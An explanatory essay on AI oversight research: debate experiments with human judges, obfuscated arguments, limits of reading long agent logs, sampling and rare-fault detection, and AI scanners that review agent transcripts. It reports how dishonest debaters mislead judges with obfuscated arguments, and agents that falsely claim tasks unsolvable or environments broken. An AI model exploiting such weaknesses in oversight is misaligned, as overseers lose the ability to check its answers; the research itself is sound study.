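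Judges in these experiments choose between two answers, one of which is right, so being more suspicious in general can't raise their scores. This setup also makes their task easier than real oversight, where both AI systems may be wrong.

### Holding a debater to an earlier statement

Suppose two AI systems debate the cancellations report before a manager who hasn't seen the file. The first opens with "The count includes every March cancellation, so 131 customers cancelled in March." The second objects that 24 rows have no date. The first replies, "As I said, the count includes every row dated in March."

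In a spoken exchange, the manager might accept this reply because it sounds like the opening statement. With a transcript, the manager can look back and see that the debater originally wrote "every March cancellation". The debater needs that broad claim to reach 131. The narrower claim about dated rows is true despite the objection, but it doesn't support that figure, because some of the undated customers may also have cancelled in March.

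This was easy to catch because the exchange was short and the opponent had pointed to the gap. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which judges often couldn't tell from a transcript who was right. People stood in for AI debaters and argued about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. But when the debaters could write freely, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. Debaters with the wrong answer ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and judges lost track of which objections those debaters had answered.

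The researchers then gave the debates more structure. In each round, both debaters made a few supporting claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but the 250-character limit on each argument left some arguments ambiguous. For example, one debater said that an iceberg's displacement increases when air escapes from it, and could decide later whether "the iceberg" had included the air.

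Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of the later debate, and quote its answers to the judge. In the cancellations debate, the second system could ask the copy of the first whether "every March cancellation" covers customers with no date in the file. If the answer is yes, the second system can show that the opening statement is false. If the answer is no, it can argue that the statement doesn't support 131. If repeated questioning produces both answers, the judge can see the contradiction.

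In one of the researchers' examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater supports this by saying that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". That is true only if "between" includes 5, which the debater has presumably already counted among the smaller primes. Under cross-examination, the debater says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5. Only 7 fits that definition, so the supporting claim is false.

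Cross-examination requires keeping a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, as well as the transcript, so that the copy can be questioned later. Developers can do this with an AI system if they still have the same model and everything it had read at that point. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to imitate the procedure, for example by going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate. The questioning happens outside the main debate, which saves the judge's time, but the judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. The rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge one reply, so an honest debater's careless answer could be used against it. The researchers thought that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they didn't report how much it improved judges' accuracy.

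### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination can't expose a mistake that the debater doesn't know how to find. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which almost every step was right. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong.

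One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes nobody has publicly identified. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no smaller prime factors, because it has none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these two statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one, for any X, could find the factors. AISI says more generally that the dishonest strategy takes little computation, while the honest opponent may have to solve a much harder problem.

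Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring large numbers is hard. They are more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. In their method, the debater asserts a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim with further claims of the same kind. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which.

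Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, one debater who says the argument is sound, and another who says it contains an error somewhere. A sound argument would look the same if a dishonest opponent made the same vague complaint. The judge therefore can't reliably decide by rejecting every argument that draws this complaint, or by accepting every argument whose opponent can't name the error.

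In this case the judge can read every line of a complete record, but finding the faulty line takes more checking than anyone can do. It may also be impossible to shorten the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form an AI can follow but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate about a long argument only if the argument is small enough for them to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would make its conclusion wrong.

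*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a problem into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks one estimate to challenge and has to say whether it is too high or too low.

This lets the estimator doubt the conclusion without finding the error. In the invented argument, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors in different steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps were right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover might show that one step is certainly right, but this would raise the estimate for that step by only a tenth of a percentage point.

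To establish a right answer, the prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in these probabilities, a condition the paper calls stability. A true conclusion may fail this condition if it depends on 1,000 steps all being almost certain. The paper argues that an honest estimator can still defeat a wrong argument in such cases, so the overseer would miss some correct answers but wouldn't have to accept false ones.

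That mathematical guarantee rests on assumptions that a human judge may not meet. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat the verifier as an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgments. A human verifier may carry out a check incorrectly. The experiments with human judges, which have used simpler forms of debate, show how often this happens.

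### From no benefit to a ten-point advantage

The earliest of these experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make judges more accurate. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

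According to Michael and colleagues, Parrish's judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds but couldn't question the debaters. They may have learned as much from skimming it as from the arguments and the short accompanying extracts. The debaters also knew that the exchange would end after one or two turns, so they had little reason to avoid claims they couldn't defend in a longer one.

Michael and colleagues changed all of these conditions. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens. Judges saw only the extracts that debaters quoted, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that judges could rely on the wording.

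The judge first estimated how likely each answer was. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, the first debater and the second debater then took turns, and the judge could ask questions or end the debate. The judge saw the debaters' replies only after both had finished, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write.

The researchers scored each judge with a formula that rewarded honest estimates and discouraged long debates:

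> Score = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who answers 50% without continuing the debate scores −1. After three continuations, a judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.30, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.47.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges of consultancies would have scored better on average by giving both answers even odds at the start, because they lost points for extra rounds and were sometimes confident in the wrong answer.

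Mistakes in the two formats had different causes. The published percentages imply 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies, and in 13 of them the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Of the 24 wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence in 11, and the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 9. Some verdicts belong to more than one category. In a debate, an opponent can present evidence that a lone consultant would hide, but the judge still has to notice it.

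Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than the humans, often repeated quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points. It was also bad at lying, as judges of its consultancies were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

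In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and automatically choosing the one most likely to persuade a judge. They recruited 30 people from an annotation platform and kept 21 as judges after training and testing. The questions were again about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read, but a tool marked quotations that matched the text.

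Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so transcripts in both formats were limited to 900 words. Some judges read a finished debate, while others could comment or ask questions after each round. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

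A judge's confidence also helped indicate whether the verdict was right. In finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Low-confidence verdicts could therefore go to a second reviewer, as they could with the web agent's ordinary log.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

Judges often have a reason to favour one answer from the start when the subject is vaccines or masks, but not when it is an obscure story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge factual claims about the disease. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o argued with citations to relevant sources, and judges could question it during three rounds.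 Sessions took about 11 minutes.

| | Right before | Right after debate | Right before | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy looks much greater for people with mainstream views because consultancy made their judgments worse. But the difference in that advantage between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

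Judges with mainstream views changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. They read arguments for a wrong answer in both formats, but they read arguments against it only in debates.

Judges' accuracy in consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. In the published figures, judges reached the right verdict in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in about 37% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 80% of the time, they would be right in about 75% of sessions, more often than in the debates. Debate is therefore most useful when an overseer has little reason to trust a single adviser. It may be a poor replacement for an adviser that is usually right, although an overseer facing an unfamiliar question may not know whether their adviser is.

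*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics that judges were unlikely to know well, such as the safety of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person read one recorded debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden source to quote from.

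Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate. The improvement is encouraging, but the judges of debates started below chance and ended only a little above it. The percentages suggest that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about 17% of the time. The final scores alone also don't clearly show a difference between debate and consultancy.

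The researchers also asked some judges about a related point after the debate, to see whether they had corrected their broader belief. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but with a p-value of 1.0, this is no evidence that the benefit carried over. Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% in groups that used weighted voting.

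### What the record itself contributes

These experiments differ in many ways, so the improvement from one to the next can't be credited to longer or better records.

| Study | Rounds and length | Judge's questions | Source evidence | Right with debate | Right with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 1 or 2 turns | No | Extracts, and 90 seconds with the passage | No better than without arguments | Not tested |
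| Michael and colleagues | 2.7 rounds on average; 750 characters per turn | Yes | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 rounds; 900 words in total | Tested with and without | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 rounds; about 11 minutes | Yes | Citations | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 rounds; 100 words per statement | No | No hidden source | 57.6% | 48.8% |

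Judges in Michael's experiments, unlike those in Parrish's, could not read the passage themselves, but they could ask questions, see verified quotations and prolong the debate. Any of these differences could have made debate more useful. Khan's judges did better than Rahman's and Carro's, but they were also answering questions about stories, had passed a selection test and had weeks of practice.

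Only live questioning was tested directly with human judges. Khan and colleagues found that people were just as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could intervene. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Perhaps the opposing debaters had already asked the important questions. The readers also had an advantage over the overhearers in the matching games, because the debaters had written every statement for a judge.

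This helps organisations, because they can send a recorded debate to several reviewers at different times. The finding may not apply to people who debate without a fixed number of rounds. In Michael and colleagues' early trials, debates without questions from the judge were confusing, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was. The judge's questions also matter more in a consultancy, because there is no opponent to question the consultant. Some of Michael's judges got useful evidence by telling the consultant exactly which quotation to extend. Even in Khan's consultancies, which were described as static, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant before the human judge read the transcript.

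The evidence on extra rounds is weaker. A second turn didn't help in Parrish's study, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that its judges, which were language models, were as accurate after one turn as after two. But six of the 24 wrong verdicts in Michael's debates came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Stopping early therefore looks risky, though to assess the risk one would also need to know how many right verdicts came after a single round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides. The possibility of another round may also improve what debaters write, even if the judge never uses it.

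The self-play experiment compared one-turn debates with pairs of consultants arguing for opposite answers. With only one turn, neither side could reply to the other, so the two formats looked the same to the judge. This helps separate the effect of training from the effect of format. Judges were still more accurate with the models trained to debate. Training against an opponent seems to have produced more useful arguments, and changing how the consultants' text was displayed could not have produced the same improvement.

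Researchers also have reasons to show judges verified quotations, but the main human experiments don't measure how much the quotations help. Khan and colleagues argue that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and a judge who couldn't read the original would have no way to find out. But they provided verified quotations in both debate and consultancy. Carro's debates had no verified quotations and much lower accuracy, but the topics, judges and starting beliefs were also different.

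In Michael's study, consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), but judges made more mistakes with consultants, so more quotation doesn't necessarily help. A quotation check confirms that the words appear in the source, but it can't show that a debater has chosen the right passage or quoted enough of it. The judges also had a panel beside the transcript that arranged the quotations in story order. This could help them notice a missing part of the plot, but the researchers didn't test judges without it.

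A debater can supply a passage the other side omitted only if they have access to it. In the cancellations example, both debaters could quote the company's file accurately and argue about the 24 undated rows, but if neither had access to the billing records, the manager wouldn't learn that nine of those customers had cancelled in March.

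## When more detail becomes more than people can read

Each transcript in Khan and colleagues' debates contained at most 900 words, so a judge could easily read all of it. Agent logs have no such limit. Storing a million tokens of text costs almost nothing, but an overseer has to find the time to read it.

### How long the reading takes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. As a rough illustration, that is about 320 tokens a minute, using the common rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

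> 1,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 750,000 words
>
> 750,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 3,151 minutes ≈ 52.5 hours

Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 68,000 hours, or about 38 years for one person who reads 1,800 hours a year.

The real figure could be well above or below this. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so a million tokens would take them about 42 to 71 hours. Agent logs also contain code, file paths and repeated tool outputs, which a reader may be able to skip or may have to study line by line. An overseer also has to compare entries and check them against evidence, which takes longer than reading them once. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students needed about a minute to judge a solution of only four to seven steps. But even a large error in the estimate would not change the conclusion, because at ten times the speed, one person would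 still need almost four years to read the 1,300 transcripts.

### Reading a sample

An organisation that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose a share p of its records contains a fault. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty record is therefore:

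> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. But if readers catch only half of the faults, they will find one in only 0.5% of records, and they need to read 598 records for the same chance of finding at least one.

| Share of records with a fault | Sample needed if readers catch every fault | Sample needed if they catch half |
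|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Whether this is practical depends on the length of the records. A 10,000-token transcript takes about half an hour to read at average speed, so reading 598 would take about eight working weeks. With million-token transcripts, the same sample would take more than 31,000 hours.

The formula assumes that each record is chosen independently. This slightly overstates the sample needed from a small collection, because a reader who doesn't return records to the pool gradually uses up the sound ones. With 13 faulty records among 1,300, a sample of 267 is enough, instead of 299. Choosing records non-randomly is a more serious problem. Faults may cluster, for instance on a day when a database was down, and a reviewer who reads only the latest 299 runs could miss them all.

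The figures for imperfect readers also assume that these readers miss faults at random, but they may miss the same kinds every time. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment, for example, missed omissions more often than contradictions. A larger sample helps only with faults the reader can recognise. In the cancellations example, a reviewer who never thinks to ask about undated rows could read 598 reports with that fault and accept every one.

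Even with perfect readers, the 95% chance applies only to finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of records. If a single run out of 1,300 did something disastrous, a random sample of 299 would have a 23% chance of including it. Sampling works well for checking whether an ordinary fault is common, but it is a poor way to find one exceptional run.

### When people see more and correct less

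A reviewer who reads fewer records can look at each one in more detail, but the extra detail doesn't always help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. Across four online experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model.

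Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw how the model calculated it, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot. Some versions of the model used only these two features and others used eight, but their predictions were the same for nearly every apartment. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

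Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though the calculation showed that the three bathrooms accounted for $1.05 million of it.

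People who saw the two-feature version of the calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Making their own estimates first gave participants a chance to notice it before the numbers appeared.

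The fourth experiment tested this explanation by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the calculation did worse than those who didn't, as before. Participants who were warned made larger corrections, and seeing the calculation no longer made a significant difference.

The researchers also considered anchoring as an explanation. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who understood the model guessed more accurately, so they started from a higher number when the model was wrong. The fourth experiment left out this step, and showing the calculation still did harm, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

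The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy, so they may have had little reason to study the numbers. The calculation also used the same amounts on every screen, whereas a reasoning transcript may state what is odd about a particular case. The experiments therefore show that true and relevant information can distract people, but not how often reasoning transcripts do so. The warning is probably the more useful finding for someone designing a log viewer. A note above the agent's log saying that 24 rows have no date might help the manager more than another page of reasoning. But someone, or some program, first has to recognise that the missing dates are unusual.

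### Detail that makes checking cheap

People may also ignore detail because using it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

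The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Following a highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than searching for the exit, but in a small maze people can find the exit themselves almost as easily as they can check a route, so the highlighting saves them little.

The researchers then gave other participants the same route as a list of directions beside the maze, beginning "left, left, up, right". People with this list accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. The list contained the same evidence as the highlighted line, but readers had to trace every step onto the maze. Many agent logs are like the list, because the reader has to match each line to a file or web page elsewhere.

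When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

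Overseers can't expect mistakes to be as obvious as a line through a wall. The researchers paired every wrong suggestion with an impossible route, but a language model can give a wrong answer with a plausible justification. The researchers could also add the blue colouring only because they knew where the mistake was.

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. To support this, they list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research, including the maze studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these tests, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. People working with the AI outperformed both in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three they also did so without the explanations.

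The pattern may be neater than the evidence justifies, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, apparently knowing how each test had turned out. They also accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. Their argument is still plausible, because many of the failed explanations only showed which facts had influenced the AI. A judge who knows that a model relied on a defendant's age still can't tell whether its prediction is right.

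Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the solutions of problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected pair matches can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Some answers, though, are easy to check in only one direction. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid route doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, if a web agent lists five tuna recipes with links, a reader can confirm them in a minute or two, but no link can show that there isn't a sixth.

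On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If the manager can open the file and count 24 undated rows, that check works whether or not the agent's reasoning reflects how it arrived at 131. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer who wants to predict how the agent will treat next month's file, but Fok and Weld's argument is only about individual decisions.

### What many experiments show on average

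Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer does when approving an AI's answer.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers, whose results are part of the analysis, found both patterns with the same experimental design.

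| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add least where an AI system does work its reviewers can't do well themselves. But an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy on ordinary cases could still be worth having if they prevent one very harmful action.

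Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference in this analysis, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That seems premature if Fok and Weld are right, because the average would combine a few explanations that let people check the answer with many that don't.

In a follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026), people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), unlike in the earlier analysis. The follow-up covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

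This doesn't establish that explanations helped people check, because an explanation can also improve people's results by persuading them to follow a more accurate AI without checking it. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures, and their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

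### Code changes and design records

Software teams had trouble with long records well before AI agents existed. In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the shared code. Reviewers can see every changed line, but they tend to report fewer problems per line as changes get larger, so many teams ask for small changes.

Reviewers can find fewer faults per line in a larger change without missing more of them. Suppose a reviewer finds four faults in a change of 100 lines and ten in a change of 1,000. The rate has fallen from 40 per 1,000 lines to 10, but most of the larger change might be routine renaming, with few faults to find. To measure detection, researchers need to know how many faults each change contained. Splitting a large change can hide a fault that arises only when two harmless-looking parts work together.

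Engineers have also tried to record the reasoning behind their designs, so that others can later see why they chose one option over another. One notation, called QOC, lists each question, the options for answering it and the criteria for choosing between them. In the cancellations example, the question might be what to do with undated rows. The options might be to leave them out or look up the dates, and the criteria might be speed and accuracy. An overseer would find a record like this useful in an agent's log.

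Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, tested how useful documents explaining the reasons behind a design are to people who weren't involved in the original decisions. Designers used them while reusing an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997) report in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including questions about the reasons for decisions and the alternatives. They weren't sufficient for the rest, which included questions about how the design carried out its functions. Someone who receives all of an agent's reasoning but not the file it worked on could have a similar problem.

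Recording the reasons also took more effort than many designers thought worthwhile. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC to about twelve software designers, who then used it to plan a safety device for a gas jet. Nearly a third of their discussion was about the notation, such as whether an idea counted as an option or a criterion, though they had received only about 20 minutes of training. Eight months later, none had used it again. Most said they hadn't had the opportunity, but one complaint was that even small parts of a design produced huge diagrams. *Design rationale* (2008), a paper on the state of this research after more than 30 years, adds that many, if not most, of the projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

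With AI systems, such a record takes little effort to write, because a model produces its reasoning as it works. Reading it is still work, and a company can run more agents far more easily than it can find more reviewers.

### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers who have time to read a record may still stop looking too soon, especially if they rarely find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people missed 46% of rare targets.

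Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets typically lead to fewer hits and fewer false alarms. This suggests that people require stronger evidence before they report a target, as the invented Reader A did at the high criterion. When targets are rare, people also give up sooner if they haven't found anything. A reviewer who stops halfway through a log will miss any fault in the second half, however good they are at recognising faults.

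Some of the misses may be slips. People who keep answering that there is no target can give that answer too quickly, and they catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last response. An overseer can reopen a log, but only if they realise they may have missed something.

The problem appears to be serious for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches and found that people were highly prone to error when looking for extremely rare items. They give the example of architectural distortion, a possible sign of cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

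People search pictures like these much faster than they read logs, so the size of the effect could be quite different for overseers. But overseers may also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and in the experiments on finding errors in AI systems' work, often between about 40% and 90% of the material was faulty. An organisation that used those results to plan a sample might therefore choose one that is too small. If 1% of records are faulty and readers miss 7% of the faults, a sample of 321 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If readers miss 30%, the sample has to be 427 records for the same chance.

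An organisation can measure the share of faults its reviewers catch by planting known faults among the records, and it can then tell reviewers which ones they missed. In laboratory searches, planted targets with feedback reduced the low-prevalence effect, but the benefit didn't carry over well to other kinds of target. Reviewers who practise on planted deletion commands may therefore get better at spotting deletions but still overlook 24 rows missing from a count.

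## What happens when AI systems read the logs for people

A language model can read a long log in minutes, and it reads the last log in a batch the same way as the first. Developers and outside evaluators therefore increasingly use analysis agents, which are AI systems that read other AI systems' logs and report on them. People then check the analysis agent's findings instead of the logs, so they need a way to tell how often those findings are wrong.

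### From a question to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps: decide what the analysis is for, prepare a database of logs, read some of them by hand, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. After their keyword search had missed many of the refusals in the computer-security logs, the researchers gave the search to a language model and defined four categories for it:

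- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: the agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: the agent avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The scanner read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. It sometimes continued the security challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify its task.

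Scanners also sometimes report things that plainly aren't in the transcript. The guide recommends making them cite the relevant passage, for example by line number. In the cancellations example, a scanner that reports an undisclosed omission should cite the entry at 09:14:09, which a reviewer can look up in seconds.

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing its verdicts, and compare the two sets of labels. The sample has to include logs that the scanner didn't flag, since flagged logs can reveal false alarms but not misses. Dubois and colleagues used 400 samples and report an F1 score of 0.998 for telling refusals from other behaviour. F1 combines both kinds of error:

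> F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The guide names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model the score describes. This matters because the guide tells users to validate a scanner again whenever they change the model.

Despite the high score, the researchers found a problem with the definition of indirect refusal when they read the results by hand. It left out cases where agents had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They added these cases to the definition, ran the scanner again and compared the results with their validation set. Fresh transcripts would have been a stricter test, because the researchers had already used the old ones to revise the definition.

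### A fault that the scores hid

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), at a cost of about $40,000. They analysed some of the logs with Docent, a tool in which a user describes a behaviour and a language model searches for matching transcripts. They started with simple questions and refined them until most spelled out a full decision procedure. For one set of web tasks, for instance, an agent counted as having verified its answer only if it had checked the key results against a second, independent source before finishing.

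One of the benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, tests how well agents handle customers' flight bookings. Its official code repository includes an agent that gives the model worked examples. The researchers spent about $1,000 running this agent with various models before their Docent analysis showed that the examples included tasks from the test itself, so they threw out all of the agent's results.

No one could have detected the leak from the scores, because a model that has seen the answer gets the same mark as one that worked it out. Once someone suspected a leak, they could easily confirm it by comparing the file with the test. Much of the value of automated log analysis may come from finding cases like this, which people can check quickly once they have been found but would take a long time to search for.

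Scores also don't show how bad a failure is. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that records only success or failure gives such an agent the same score of zero as an agent that did nothing.

The researchers checked at least 30 flagged transcripts by hand for each of three questions. The scanner's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 87%, 94% and 100%. The researchers didn't measure how many faults it missed, because searching long transcripts for them is much harder than checking flags. Precision doesn't measure the share of faults found, so a scanner that found only 10 of 100 faults and flagged nothing else would still have a precision of 100%.

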